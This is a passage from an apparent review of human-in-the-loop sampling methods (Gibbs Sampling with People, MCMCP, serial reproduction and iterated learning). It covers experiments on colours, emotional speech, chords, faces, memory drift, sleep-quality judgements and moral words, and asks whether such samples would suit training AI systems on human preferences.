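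A conference reviewer of Harrison and colleagues' work raised the same concern about the colour results. The aggregated samples looked far more alike than the others, and the reviewer had thought such experiments aimed to capture the full shape of the distribution. Aggregated chains may be fine for a developer who wants one acceptable default, but they would be a bad choice for measuring disagreement about how an AI system should behave.

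### How large is the advantage for colours?

Harrison and colleagues compared three versions of the method for finding colours that match eight words: "chocolate", "cloud", "eggshell", "grass", "lavender", "lemon", "strawberry" and "sunset". In the first version, 57 participants made two-way choices. In the second, 53 participants used a slider. In the third, 312 participants used a slider, and ten answers were averaged at each step. Each version had five chains of 30 steps per word. Another 322 people then rated how well the resulting colours matched the words, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"), with about five ratings per colour.

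The slider chains improved faster and reached higher ratings than the two-way choices, and averaging raised the ratings further. Harrison and colleagues plot this advantage as curves but don't give a single number for its size. In their follow-up analyses, the two-way chains still had the wrong colour for chocolate, eggshell and lavender even after all the samples from the seventh step onwards were averaged. Lemon wasn't yellow enough, and strawberry and sunset weren't red enough.

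Several other explanations for the result are possible, and Harrison and colleagues checked the main ones:

- **Time.** Setting a slider takes longer than choosing between two colours. They multiplied the number of steps by the median time per answer, and the plain slider was still clearly ahead. Averaging ten answers did worse than the plain slider for the first few steps' worth of time, then overtook it.
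- **Proposal width.** Another 153 people made two-way choices with proposals of five different widths, from 10 to 50 on the colour scales. Narrow proposals often failed to reach the right colour within 30 steps, and wide ones reached it but couldn't refine it. No width was much better than the original 30.
- **Wording.** A further 190 people answered one of three questions, about which colour best matched the word, which was most typical of it, or which was most likely to belong to the category. The researchers looked at the samples and could see no systematic difference. This was a judgement by eye, so small effects could have escaped it.
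- **Aggregation.** In another version, 302 people made two-way choices with ten votes per step. The ratings improved only slightly, because the result of ten votes is still a choice between two colours.

The setup may still have put two-way choices at a disadvantage. The program used the same proposal width for all three dimensions, although the hue scale is 3.6 times as long as the other two. It also treated saturation and lightness as circles, so a proposal that went past white wrapped around to almost black. From a colour with a lightness of 90, this would happen to about 37% of proposals. Harrison and colleagues expected little effect because they thought their target colours were near the middle of these scales, but clouds and eggshells are very light. Narrower proposals would have wrapped around less often, but they didn't do better overall, so wrapping can't explain the whole gap between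 two-way choices and the slider. Better tuning might have closed some of that gap, though one advantage of the slider is that it doesn't need this tuning.

The colour chains were also short. The stick-figure experiment discarded the first 250 choices in each chain as burn-in, more than eight times the length of a whole colour chain. The comparison therefore shows which method finds good colours quickly, but it is weak evidence about which would be more accurate after a thousand steps.

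A high rating also doesn't show that a method has found the correct distribution, since a method that produced only the single favourite colour would get the best ratings of all. Harrison and colleagues therefore compared the spread of hues for four of the words with their benchmark ratings of random colours. The two-way choices had extra peaks at the wrong hues, such as red for grass, orange for lavender and blue for lemon, so their poor ratings did not come simply from showing a wider range of acceptable colours. The researchers made this comparison by eye too, and left a numerical measure of the match for later work.

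One reviewer concluded that plain GSP was only "a bit better" and that most of the benefit came from aggregation. When time was controlled for, plain GSP did best in short experiments, which suggests that the reviewer's conclusion doesn't hold for them. Aggregation did better later, but it used ten answers for every one in the plain version and lost most of the variety.

### Emotional speech

In the second experiment, Harrison and colleagues asked participants to make a female speaker sound angry, happy or sad by adjusting recordings of her saying three emotionally neutral sentences. The sliders controlled seven dimensions: the duration, the level, range and slope of the pitch, the roughness of the voice, and the speed and depth of a wobble in its loudness. Each slider had 25 positions.

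Here 110 people each completed two chains on their own. Each chain started from the original recording and went through the seven sliders three times, for 21 steps. Sad voices were slow and slightly hoarse, with little variation in pitch. Happy voices were fast and high with a wide pitch range, while angry ones were fast and low with a falling pitch. These results broadly agree with earlier research, much of which used recordings of actors.

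Another 161 people rated how angry, happy and sad the results sounded. The ratings improved during the first round of sliders and then levelled off. On average, the intended emotion scored 0.9 points higher than the other two on a four-point scale. The difference is clear but not enormous, perhaps because the seven changes to a single speaker's neutral sentences are not enough to make a voice sound really furious.

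Because the researchers kept whole samples, they could also see which features varied together, which an average voice would not show. Slower sad voices tended to be hoarser (r = 0.28), but there was no such relationship for anger or happiness.

The experiment also checked whether memory affected the results, since someone who works through a whole chain hears many similar sounds in a row, and earlier ones could affect later answers. When 57 new participants built chains in which each step came from a different person, the voices had features and ratings similar to those from the single-person chains. This comparison used group averages, so it doesn't show that individuals agree with each other.

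### Chords with more than one favourite

In the chord experiment, participants adjusted a three-note chord to make it as "pleasant" as possible. The two dimensions were the distances of the upper two notes from the lowest, each ranging from 0.5 to 11 semitones (a semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys, and twelve make an octave). The sliders were continuous, so most positions fell between the keys of a piano. Harrison and colleagues ran 50 chains of 40 steps with 134 participants, without aggregation.

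The participants still made chords that clustered around whole numbers of semitones. They avoided notes one or six semitones above the lowest, intervals considered dissonant in Western music theory. The clusters included the major chord, with notes four and seven semitones above the lowest, and several other common chords. A separate group of 168 people gave higher ratings to chords from later in the chains. They also rated the peaks of the smoothed distribution significantly higher than the raw samples, as expected when individual answers are noisy.

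The individual chains kept jumping between distant chords and never settled on one, as should happen when sampling from many good answers. It was hard to get enough movement between possible kinds of apple in the fruit experiment, which used two-way choices. A slider makes such movement easier because a participant can skip over the bad chords between two good ones, as long as the good ones differ along only one dimension.

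A later study, *Timbral effects on consonance disentangle psychoacoustic mechanisms* (Marjieh, Harrison and colleagues, 2024), gives the strongest evidence that the peaks are in the right places. The researchers tested whether the pleasantness of a chord depends on the kind of tones that make it up. An ordinary musical tone contains higher tones, called harmonics, at exact multiples of its lowest frequency. The researchers stretched or compressed the spacing of these harmonics. According to one theory, chords sound unpleasant when harmonics from different notes nearly coincide and interfere with each other. If so, stretching the harmonics should also stretch the intervals that people like.

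For two-note chords, the researchers collected ratings of randomly chosen intervals and smoothed them. With ordinary tones, the ratings had a peak near the octave, at 12.04 semitones, which moved to 12.78 with stretched tones. The researchers switched to GSP for three-note chords because ratings would have been spread too thinly over a two-dimensional space. They ran 200 chains of 40 steps for each kind of tone, with 228 participants for the ordinary tones and 462 for the stretched and compressed ones.

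In the slider chains, the preferred distance between the lowest and highest notes was 12.04 semitones for ordinary tones and 12.80 for stretched ones. These values almost exactly match those from the ratings, although the method, participants and chords were different. With compressed tones the distance fell to 11.20. The match with the ratings is important because the ratings were of other chords, whereas most of the earlier checks relied only on people's opinions of the samples themselves.

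Marjieh and colleagues also split the data for ordinary tones in half many times and compared the maps of pleasant chords from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.93. For chords on the usual twelve-note scale, the results correlated at 0.73 with an earlier laboratory study, which is good but leaves room for real differences. Both figures describe a group, and a group's map can be very reliable without matching any particular listener. These chains can't show how much people's tastes vary. Agreement about where the peaks are also doesn't prove that their relative heights are right, since those still depend on γ.

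### Faces from an image generator

A photograph of a face contains too many pixel values to adjust one by one, so Harrison and colleagues used StyleGAN, a neural network trained on a large set of photographs to produce realistic faces. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation in the network's internal description of a face, and turned the first ten into sliders. A single slider might change the apparent age, the angle of the head and the background at once.

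The study ran three chains of 50 steps for each of six words: "attractive", "fun", "intelligent", "serious", "trustworthy" and "youthful". Each step passed on the average of five answers. The 293 participants were from the United States, and 179 other people rated the results. One round of the ten sliders was usually enough to reach faces that fitted the word, and later rounds improved them little. The exception was "trustworthy", which the chains did not capture well. They did no better in two further versions of the experiment, one of which also included participants from other countries.

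Ten dimensions and fifty answers per round are few for something as complicated as a face, but the result depends heavily on which ten dimensions are used. In a test with the word "attractive", two other ways of finding the main dimensions worked about as well as the original. Using dimensions 71 to 80 instead of 1 to 10 led to poor ratings, because moving those sliders hardly changed the picture.

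The directions also come from the network, not from how people think about faces. A reviewer considered the face experiment the most doubtful and wanted to see chains from a generator trained on different images before drawing conclusions about people. Harrison and colleagues then ran chains with a generator trained on painted portraits. These chains again produced faces that seemed to fit the words, but the faces were very different. The samples inherit the generator's biases as well as its style. Cherep and colleagues add that StyleGAN's directions are sometimes recognisable but often mix several features. In their own work with a newer generator, they used a program to find 64 directions for each subject, then picked ten recognisable and useful ones by hand.

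In another version, about a personal preference, participants had to "find the person that you would most like to date". The researchers kept men and women in separate chains, and most of the final faces were of the other gender. This illustrates the problem with aggregation. If men and women had set the same sliders and the program had averaged their answers, the chains would probably have drifted towards faces between male and female, hiding the clearest fact about the participants' preferences.

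### Different questions about the same images

Later studies have mostly stayed with sight and sound. Cherep and colleagues list studies of musical chords, singing, emotional speech, visual patterns and visual aesthetics. None of these topics is moral or political, so the evidence for sliders is limited to what people find pleasant, beautiful or fitting.

In *Using Gibbs Sampling with People to characterize perceptual and aesthetic evaluations*, Van Geert and Jacoby (2024) asked 98 participants to adjust images of 36 identical shapes arranged in a grid. Sliders changed the shapes' colour, size and form, which ranged from diamond through circle to square. Depending on the chain, participants had to make the image as ordered, complex, pleasant or interesting as possible. There were 50 chains of 24 steps for each of these four criteria.

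The four words led to clearly different images. Participants who wanted order chose squares 3.6 times as often as if all shapes were equally likely, and circles 0.7 times as often. For pleasantness, the figures were 0.9 for squares and 1.8 for circles. Blue was popular for both. For interest, people preferred purple, diamonds and slightly overlapping shapes. The researchers again compared random halves of the data, and the average correlations were between 0.79 and 0.90.

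They then let the odd and even shapes in the grid vary separately, which doubled the number of dimensions to six. They used 195 participants and chains of 48 steps. The results were less stable, even with about twice as many people. For pleasantness, the reliability of the difference between the two sets of shapes was 0.68, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.83. One round of sliders may be enough to find a good face, but mapping a whole distribution takes many more answers as the dimensions increase.

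In the simpler grids, the three dimensions were also nearly independent. Interactions between them accounted for less than 2% of the total variation in people's choices, as measured by entropy. A researcher could have learned almost as much by studying colour, shape and size separately. A chain is more useful for something like a chord, where the best place for one note depends on where the other is.

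## What do chains of memory and learning reveal?

With two-way choices and sliders, people judge which item fits best. In an older family of experiments, people only repeat what they saw, heard or learned, and each answer goes to the next person. In *serial reproduction*, each person reproduces from memory what the previous person produced, as in the children's game of telephone. In *iterated learning*, each person learns from examples made by the previous learner, then makes examples for the next one. Nobody is asked for a preference, but people's mistakes tend to go in the same direction, so they add up.

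Serial reproduction goes back to experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) describes two of them. In one, a chain of English speakers retold a Native American folk tale called "The War of the Ghosts", and many of the supernatural details disappeared or turned into things familiar in English culture. In the other, people copied an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl from memory, and it ended up as a cat. Bartlett concluded that people's cultural expectations distort their memories and that a chain exaggerates the distortion. This was plausible, but he couldn't check it without a separate measure of what his participants expected.

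### Why memories drift

Suppose the lines that people are used to seeing have an average length of 50 mm, and someone glimpses a line that looks 100 mm long. The glimpse is imprecise, and very long lines are rare, so the line is probably somewhat shorter than it looked. The person's best guess combines what they saw with their *prior*, which is what they expected before seeing the evidence. If both the prior and the errors of perception follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives an average reproduction of

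w × (length seen) + (1 − w) × (prior mean).

The weight w is σ₀²/(σ₀² + σₓ²), where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the prior and σₓ is that of the errors. If the prior is twice as wide as the errors, w is 0.8. A chain that starts at 100 mm then has an expected length of 50 + 50 × 0.8ⁿ after n people:

| People so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.8 | 100 | 90 | 82 | 66 | 55 | 51 |
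| w = 0.95 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 80 | 68 |

Each person's correction makes their own memory more accurate on average. But the next person treats the corrected length as a new observation and corrects it again, until almost no trace of the original length remains. The second row shows that this takes much longer when people perceive the line more precisely, and a chain doesn't work without some forgetting or misperception.

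### The proof that chains converge to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a much more general result. Their learners infer a hypothesis h from data d. The hypothesis might be a language and the data a few sentences, or the hypothesis might be the true length of a line and the data a glimpse of it. After seeing d, a learner gives each hypothesis the *posterior* probability

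p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d).

Here p(h) is the prior, and p(d|h) is the probability of the data if h is true. The term p(d) is the *prior predictive distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible set of data if someone draws a hypothesis from the prior and then produces data from it. The learner draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior, then uses it to produce data for the next learner.

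Now suppose that, at some point in the chain, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h is exactly p(h). The next learner then sees data d with probability p(d), and adopts h with probability

Σ p(h|d) p(d) = Σ p(d|h) p(h) = p(h),

where both sums run over all possible data. The first step uses Bayes' rule, with p(d) cancelling. The second holds because the probabilities of all the data that h could produce add up to 1. So once the learners' hypotheses follow the prior, they continue to follow it, and the data they produce follow the prior predictive distribution.

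This is Gibbs sampling, as in the slider chains. Here, each learner draws a hypothesis given the data, then draws new data given that hypothesis. Known results about Gibbs samplers therefore apply, and the distance from the prior shrinks by roughly a constant factor with each learner. The proof doesn't require human learners, so researchers can also run these chains on language models.

The chain must be able to get from any hypothesis to any other. If two languages differed in every respect and nobody made mistakes, every later learner would speak the first learner's language. Learners must also judge correctly how the data came about and all have the same prior. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* entry, what happens in mixed populations is still an open question.

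Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to cover more than considered beliefs. They suggest thinking of a hypothesis's prior as how little evidence a learner needs to adopt it. That depends on experience in other areas, the limits of working memory and anything else that makes an idea easy to pick up.

### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

The proof assumes probability matching, as did one of the arguments for Barker's rule. The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead.

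Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the difference with two languages. Suppose learners have a prior of 60% for language A and 40% for language B. The languages have the same names for half of all objects and different names for the rest. Each learner hears one utterance about one object, and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. If learners sample, 60% of them speak A in the long run, whichever language the first learner spoke.

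If learners always pick the more probable language, they choose A whenever the utterance is about an object on which the languages agree, because such an utterance gives no evidence. B is passed on only when its speaker correctly names an object on which the languages differ, which happens 47.5% of the time, so B is lost 52.5% of the time. A is lost only when its speaker misnames such an object, which happens 2.5% of the time. The long-run share of A is therefore 52.5/(52.5 + 2.5), or about 95%.

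The result also depends on how much data each learner gets:

| Utterances heard by each learner | Share of A if learners sample | Share of A if they pick the most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 85% |

Worse, any prior for A between 50% and 95% gives the same numbers in the last column, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one would look identical. The unknown γ causes a similar problem in chains of choices.

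Memory chains have the same weakness. In the earlier example with lines, the standard deviation is 10 mm for the prior and 5 mm for errors. Xu and Griffiths consider people who store either a random draw from the posterior or its average, and who reproduce what they stored either with errors or perfectly. In all four combinations the chain settles around 50 mm. But its standard deviation is 11.2 mm if both storage and reproduction are noisy, 8.3 mm if only reproduction is, 7.5 mm if only storage is, and zero if neither is. Xu and Griffiths point out that the data from such an experiment cannot show which version is correct. The centre of the distribution is therefore much better supported than its width.

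### Remembering the width of a fish

Xu and Griffiths tested the theory with the same kind of training as the first MCMCP experiment, but their fish varied in width. One group learned about farmed fish averaging 3.66 cm in width, and another about fish averaging 4.72 cm. Participants then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted a second fish to match it. In each group, the first person saw 120 widths spread evenly over the whole range, and each later person saw the previous person's 120 answers.

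The first people in the two groups produced nearly the same average widths, 4.22 and 4.21 cm. After 18 people, the averages were 3.20 and 3.68 cm. The group trained on wider fish ended up with wider fish, as the theory predicts. But the gap was less than half the gap in training, and both averages were too low.

Xu and Griffiths suspected that people already expected fish to be narrower than the trained averages. They ran the memory task with no training, and the chains of 28 people settled around 3.54 cm, well below the average starting width of 4.19 cm. This explains only some of the shortfall, because if people had combined an expectation of 3.54 cm with training at 3.66 cm, their chains should have ended between the two, not at 3.20 cm.

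A slight tendency to draw fish too narrow could account for the rest. In the experiment with training, each person moved the width about a third of the way towards the chain's long-run average. At that rate, an extra error of 1 mm at every step shifts the final average by about 3 mm. A chain amplifies any consistent error, whether it comes from what people expect or from how they use the equipment.

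Xu and Griffiths also tested whether a chain can preserve two separate peaks. They trained people on red fish averaging 3.66 cm and blue fish averaging 4.72 cm, then showed them grey fish, which could be of either kind. Two bell curves fitted the results significantly better than one for 18 of 34 people, while two other statistical measures gave counts of 22 and 15. When the colours were visible, two curves fitted significantly better for 34 of 35 people. So a memory chain can reveal that people expect two kinds of thing, but it failed to do so for about half of the individuals, even though they had just been taught both kinds.

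### Lifespans, films and straight lines

Training gives researchers a known answer, but only for something participants learned an hour earlier. In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) instead used everyday quantities whose real distributions are on record. For example, they asked participants how long a 39-year-old man would live. If a participant said 78, the program picked a random age between 0 and 78, say 52, and later presented the same question about a 52-year-old. Because the computer generated the data, only the participant's inferences had to match the theory.

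Each of 35 people answered 20 questions about each of eight quantities, including film takings, the length of poems and the reigns of pharaohs, with the questions mixed together. Each quantity had five possible starting values, and after one to four questions the answers no longer differed significantly by starting value. There were only about seven people per starting value, so the test could have missed real differences that lasted longer.

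For six of the quantities, the researchers could compare the last ten answers with real data. They used the real distributions to predict how a Bayesian participant would have answered the same questions, and the predictions matched the answers with an average r² of 0.93. The lowest r² was 0.79, for the running times of films. These values slightly overstate the match, because they compare two lists of numbers sorted from small to large, which nearly always correlate well. When the researchers compared the answers directly with the real distributions, the spread of the answers was wrong for film takings and for pharaohs.

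Still, the chains for different quantities settled on clearly different distributions, even though the same people answered all of them. If people had just drifted towards easy answers as they got tired, the distributions should have looked alike. The results also count against the rival theory that each person remembers only about two examples of each quantity. Such a person would soon have given the same answer every time, but most participants didn't.

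Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe people's priors separately from how people choose their answers. The answers look as if people had accurate priors and sampled from their posteriors, but a different prior combined with a different way of choosing could produce the same answers.

The same three researchers had earlier run learning chains with 288 students. Each student saw a horizontal bar, guessed the height of a matching vertical bar, and then saw the correct height. After 50 examples, they made 50 guesses without feedback, and these guesses became the examples for the next student. The first student in each chain learned one of four relationships: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shape or random pairs. Each relationship was used in eight chains of nine students.

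Of the 32 chains, 28 ended with a rising line, the relationship that people learn most easily. Eight of those had started with one, so it is more informative that 20 of the other 24 chains ended with one. Three chains ended with a falling line and one had not settled. This is strong evidence that the rising line has the highest prior, but chains of nine students are too short to show how much weight the falling line gets. Two of the three chains that ended with a falling line had started with one and may not have had time to leave it.

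In *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish found much the same with simple categories. People saw some members of a category, defined by three yes-or-no features, and picked the full category those members most likely came from. Their choice determined which members they saw next. Categories already known to be easy to learn soon became the most common choices.

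### Remembering where a dot was

In the studies so far, researchers had a good idea of the right answer beforehand. In *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations*, Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues (2021) used chains to map how people remember positions in a picture, which nobody had done in detail. Each participant saw a dot on a picture and then replaced it from memory, and the next participant saw the dot where the last one had put it. Across 85 experiments with 9,202 people, the researchers ran about 500 chains of 20 steps for each picture.

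The dots began at random positions and drifted towards particular places. On simple shapes they gathered near edges and corners. Earlier studies had asked people to reproduce each dot just once, then fitted a model with a few attracting points, such as the centres of the four quarters of a circle. The chains showed more of these points, in different places, and didn't require the researchers to decide in advance how many points to include.

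A chain's dots may gather near corners because people expect them there, or because people remember positions there more precisely. If memory is more precise there, dots that arrive make only small moves afterwards, so they tend to stay even if nobody expects them there.

Langlois and colleagues asked other participants whether a dot had moved slightly between two views of the same picture. Small movements were easier to notice near the corners. They should have been harder to notice there if people's precision were the same everywhere and their expectations pulled dots towards corners. For the natural images, the maps of accuracy correlated with the maps from the chains at between 0.76 and 0.93, after correction for measurement noise. The researchers propose that the visual system represents some parts of a picture in more detail, which produces both the greater precision and the pull towards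 those parts.

Both explanations fitted the chains well, so choosing between them took a separate experiment. The chains alone showed where people's answers end up but not why. In this case, the "prior" seems to largely reflect where people see well.

### Sentences passed from ear to ear

A game of telephone with spoken sentences is the closest these experiments come to the outputs of a language model. For *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021) recruited 266 people online. Each listened to a recording, repeated what they had heard, and typed a transcript. The chains started from 40 ten-word sentences and produced 2,999 recordings.

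One chain began with "your teeth begin breaking up the food by chewing it". Somebody heard "her teeth ended up breaking as the food got hard", and the next person turned this into "her key ended up breaking off into her car". Several people later, it had become "the key ended up opening the lock". Most of the changes replaced odd wording with more ordinary wording that sounded similar.

Meylan and colleagues studied what people expect others to say by using the chains to compare statistical models of language. The models that represented the grammatical structure of the preceding words best predicted how sentences changed along the chains. The chains didn't need to converge fully, because even a partial drift shows how people's expectations change the sentences. This makes the method usable on sentences, even though the number of possible sentences is enormous. But a partly converged chain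 still depends on its starting sentence, so how often a sentence appears in it doesn't measure how strongly people expect that sentence.

### One person or many, data or beliefs

In theory, a chain should reach the same result whether one person or many people produce it, as long as everyone has the same prior. Xu and Griffiths found roughly this in their fish experiment. When each person reproduced their own earlier answers, the averages in the two groups were 3.32 and 4.01 cm, compared with 3.20 and 3.68 cm in the chains of 18 people.

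The two designs don't always agree so well. In *Hierarchical structures emerge from the cultural transmission* (Nakata and Takezawa, 2023), people memorised sequences of twelve coloured flashes. Over ten rounds the sequences became more regular in both designs, but more so when each round went to a new person. Practice may be part of the reason, because someone who stays for all ten rounds gets better at the task, and sequences change more slowly when people remember them better. The single-person chains also used 30 sequences per round instead of 60, so the comparison isn't exact.

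In all these chains, people pass on examples or reproductions, but not their conclusions or how sure they are. This is why the original information disappears. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) models learners who pass on their beliefs instead. If the next learner receives those beliefs perfectly and uses them as a prior, the chain does as well as one learner who has seen all the evidence.

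In their simulations, each learner used one observation to help estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, then passed on a compressed version of their beliefs. When the message could carry less than about 7 bits of information, later learners did worse than the first generation. Beyond about 9 bits, extra capacity made little difference, and knowledge built up almost as if communication were perfect. Real people can also give each other reasons, which these simulations leave out. The human experiments in this section come closer to the extreme of very limited communication, so they can't show what people would conclude after pooling what they know.

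### Expecting and wanting

The researcher can ask for the most pleasant chord or the best answer in a chain of choices or slider settings, but in a memory chain the task is always to reproduce the original accurately. Participants' expectations affect the result only where their memory fails.

Suppose people had to reproduce an AI system's medical advice from memory, each working from the previous person's version. They might add a warning to see a doctor because they have come to expect one, even if they find them annoying. After enough people, nearly every answer would contain the warning. A developer who trained the system on these answers as samples of what people want would be teaching it to do something its users dislike.

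Learning chains have a similar problem with rules. If each person had to infer a moral rule from the previous person's verdicts, a simple rule would survive more easily than one with several exceptions, just as the rising line replaced the U-shape. People might still defend every exception as important if asked.

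## Do the chains measure values, likings or what people find typical?

Unlike memory chains, chains that use choices or sliders let researchers ask about more than expectations, but researchers still have to find out which question people actually answered. For an AI system, at least four targets are worth separating: what people expect, what they find typical of a category, what they like, and what they would still endorse after learning the relevant facts, hearing the arguments and taking time to think.

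### Four questions about the same replies

Suppose a user pastes a biopsy report into an AI assistant and asks what it means. The report describes a serious cancer, and the assistant could send one of four replies. A cautious reply says that only a doctor can interpret the report. A solemn one begins "I'm afraid I have bad news" and continues like a doctor in a film. A soothing one talks about new treatments and leaves out that this cancer often comes back. A plain one says that the report describes cancer, explains what it doesn't settle, and asks how much more the user wants to know. The same person could pick a different reply each time the question changes:

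| Question | Target | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply is an assistant more likely to send? | Expectation | Cautious, because assistants often refer people to a doctor |
| Which reply is a more typical example of breaking bad news? | Typicality | Solemn, because it resembles scenes that people know |
| Which reply would you rather read? | Liking | Soothing, because it is the least upsetting |
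| Thinking about what the patient has to decide next, which reply should the assistant send? | Endorsement after reflection | Plain, because the patient needs the facts |

Expectation and typicality can differ. A reviewer of Harrison and colleagues' paper gave the example that people judge taller trees to be more typical, although very tall trees are statistically unusual. The reviewer found it hard to say whether picking up such judgements is a strength or a flaw in a method. It is a strength for a psychologist studying how people think about trees, but it would mislead anyone who took the samples for a survey of real trees.

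The mathematics of the chains is the same whether participants judge by their values, their likings or what they find typical. The utility ℓ describes whatever criterion they actually used, so a chain settles just as well if everyone misreads the question. The usual checks are whether chains with different starting points meet and whether random halves of the data agree. Both can pass even if every participant is judging how typical the replies are instead of how good they are.

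The problem is worse if participants read the question in different ways. Suppose people who think about typicality choose the solemn reply over the plain one 80% of the time, and people who think about what the assistant should do choose the plain one 80% of the time. If each group gives half of the answers, each reply is chosen 50% of the time. A chain that moves between the two replies would spend half its time at each, so people would seem to have no preference even though each group has a strong one.

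People seem to follow the wording of a question when the words have obviously different meanings. Van Geert and Jacoby's participants made clearly different images when the goal was order instead of pleasantness. Harrison and colleagues saw no systematic difference when they varied the wording of the colour question, but the colour that best matches "lavender" is also a typical lavender, so this experiment couldn't show what happens when the right answers differ. It is less certain that people would distinguish "the reply I'd rather read" from "the reply the assistant should send", since both questions ask which reply is better in some sense.

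### What makes a good night's sleep?

*What Sways People's Judgment of Sleep Quality?* (Ramlee, Sanborn and Tang, 2017) is the study that comes closest to sampling preferences over written text. It examines what leads people to call a night's sleep good. Clinicians often ask patients to rate their sleep quality, and patients often ask what the term means. Longer questionnaires avoid this problem by specifying in advance which factors count and how much.

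The researchers instead wrote a short first-person account of a night and the days before and after it, with 17 attributes that a program could change. These included the hours slept, how many times the person woke up, and their mood the next day. One attribute had five options and the other 16 had three each, giving 3¹⁶ × 5 = 215,233,605 possible accounts.

Ramlee and colleagues recruited 100 young adults, half of whom had symptoms of insomnia. Each participant read 48 pairs of accounts of a night's sleep. Half of the pairs came with the question "Which describes a better night of sleep?", and the rest asked which described a worse one. The program chose the pairs by MCMCP, and each proposal randomly changed an average of 4.6 attributes of the current account. Participants could see only one account at a time and open each at most twice. The researchers hoped this would make people imagine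 the whole night instead of comparing the accounts line by line.

Each participant answered 12 questions in each of four chains, and the next participant continued from where they stopped. The researchers excluded seven people who answered implausibly fast and six whose answers began the chains, leaving 87 people and 4,176 choices. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each option changed the odds that people would choose an account. For example, all else equal, people were twice as likely to pick an account in which the sleeper fell asleep in no time as one in which the sleeper took a long time.

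Eleven of the 17 attributes had a significant effect. To rank them, the researchers tested how well each one predicted the choices by itself, using a score that penalises complicated models. Lower scores are better:

| Attribute | Score |
|---|---|
| Total sleep time | 5,668 |
| Feeling refreshed on waking | 5,674 |
| Mood the next day | 5,714 |
| Motivation to get up | 5,727 |
| Waking during the night | 5,733 |
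| Time taken to fall asleep | 5,741 |
| How well the previous day went | 5,808 |

People judged a night's sleep partly by what happened afterwards. Waking up during the night was especially bad if the person also felt unrefreshed in the morning, and mattered less if they felt at least somewhat refreshed. Good and poor sleepers did not differ significantly in how they weighed the attributes.

No single attribute predicted people's choices well. Knowing only the total sleep time raises the average probability assigned to the choices people made from 50%, the level of a coin toss, to about 51%. The gain is small partly because the program changed fewer than five attributes at a time, so most pairs didn't differ in sleep time. The ranking gives evidence about which attributes matter more, but it doesn't mean that sleep time determines people's choices.

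It is unclear which of the four targets the sleep study reached. Participants judged the quality of sleep, which is closer to a preference than anything in the colour or fish experiments. But a "better night of sleep" could be the night a person would rather have or the one that best fits their idea of good sleep. Ramlee and colleagues point out that their top attributes resemble statements from a questionnaire about unhelpful beliefs, such as the belief that one needs eight hours to function. Someone who holds that belief might choose the longer night because it sounds healthier, whether or not they would enjoy it more. The most preferred account also describes the sleeper as only "somewhat refreshed" and "somewhat sociable". People are unlikely to want to be less than fully refreshed, so part of this is probably noise.

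If participants had ignored the word "worse", the weights for the two questions would have conflicted. The weights differed significantly only for feeling refreshed, which mattered more in picking the better night than in picking the worse one. This suggests that participants understood the question, but both versions ask about sleep quality, so comparing them can't separate liking from typicality.

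The timing of the question may also matter. *Judgement of sleep quality of the previous night changes*, a later study, asked people to rate the same night at several times of day and found that their ratings changed. The researchers had expected people to revise their ratings in line with their mood, activities and pain during the day. A chain that ran from breakfast until evening would then be sampling judgements that change while it runs.

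The sleep study also estimated people's preferences with a regression rather than from the chain's samples. MCMCP chose the questions, and the regression fitted weights to the answers, much as a developer fits a reward model. The study is good evidence that a chain can steer questions through a very large set of written descriptions, but not that people's weights determine how often each description turns up in the chain.

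### Words about morality

No published study appears to have used a chain to sample people's moral or political values, meaning what they think is right or which policies they support. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) lists earlier experiments on positions in pictures, facial features, the strength of causes, colour names and other topics. The only one about morality, by Hsu and colleagues, measured something narrower than values.

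The study used 160 words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for moral foundations theory. The theory divides moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, and the list had 32 words for each. According to the theory, conservatives care about all five, while liberals mainly care about harm and fairness. The program usually proposed a word similar in meaning to the current one, but 10% of the time it proposed a random word.

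The researchers recruited 251 Americans online, who each completed four chains of 100 choices. The question was always "Which of these two words is most relevant to morality?" Hsu and colleagues then compared the choices of the 131 people who described themselves as liberal with those of the 52 who described themselves as conservative:

| | Harm | Fairness | Group loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
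| Liberals | 27% | 29% | 10% | 13% | 21% |
| Conservatives | 15% | 19% | 10% | 15% | 41% |

If people had chosen at random, every number would be close to 20%. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and Hsu and colleagues consider it consistent with the theory, but the match is rather loose. The theory predicts that conservatives care more about both loyalty and authority, but loyalty got 10% from both groups and authority got nearly the same share from each. Most of the difference comes from purity, which Hsu and colleagues acknowledge had not stood out in this way in the earlier research.

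The question is about relevance, not endorsement. Someone may choose "cruelty" over "politeness" because cruelty is a more serious moral matter, not because they are in favour of it. Words about purity may also just be closer in meaning to the word "morality" than words about groups are. The chains show that liberals and conservatives associate different words with morality, but they don't show what either group would want an AI system to do.

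Still, the experiment shows that a chain can run on a fixed list of texts without sliders or numerical dimensions. Hsu and colleagues think the method would be easy to extend from single words to paragraphs and whole documents. A researcher could therefore replace the words with policies or replies and ask participants which of two they would support.

### Should anyone train an AI system on the samples?

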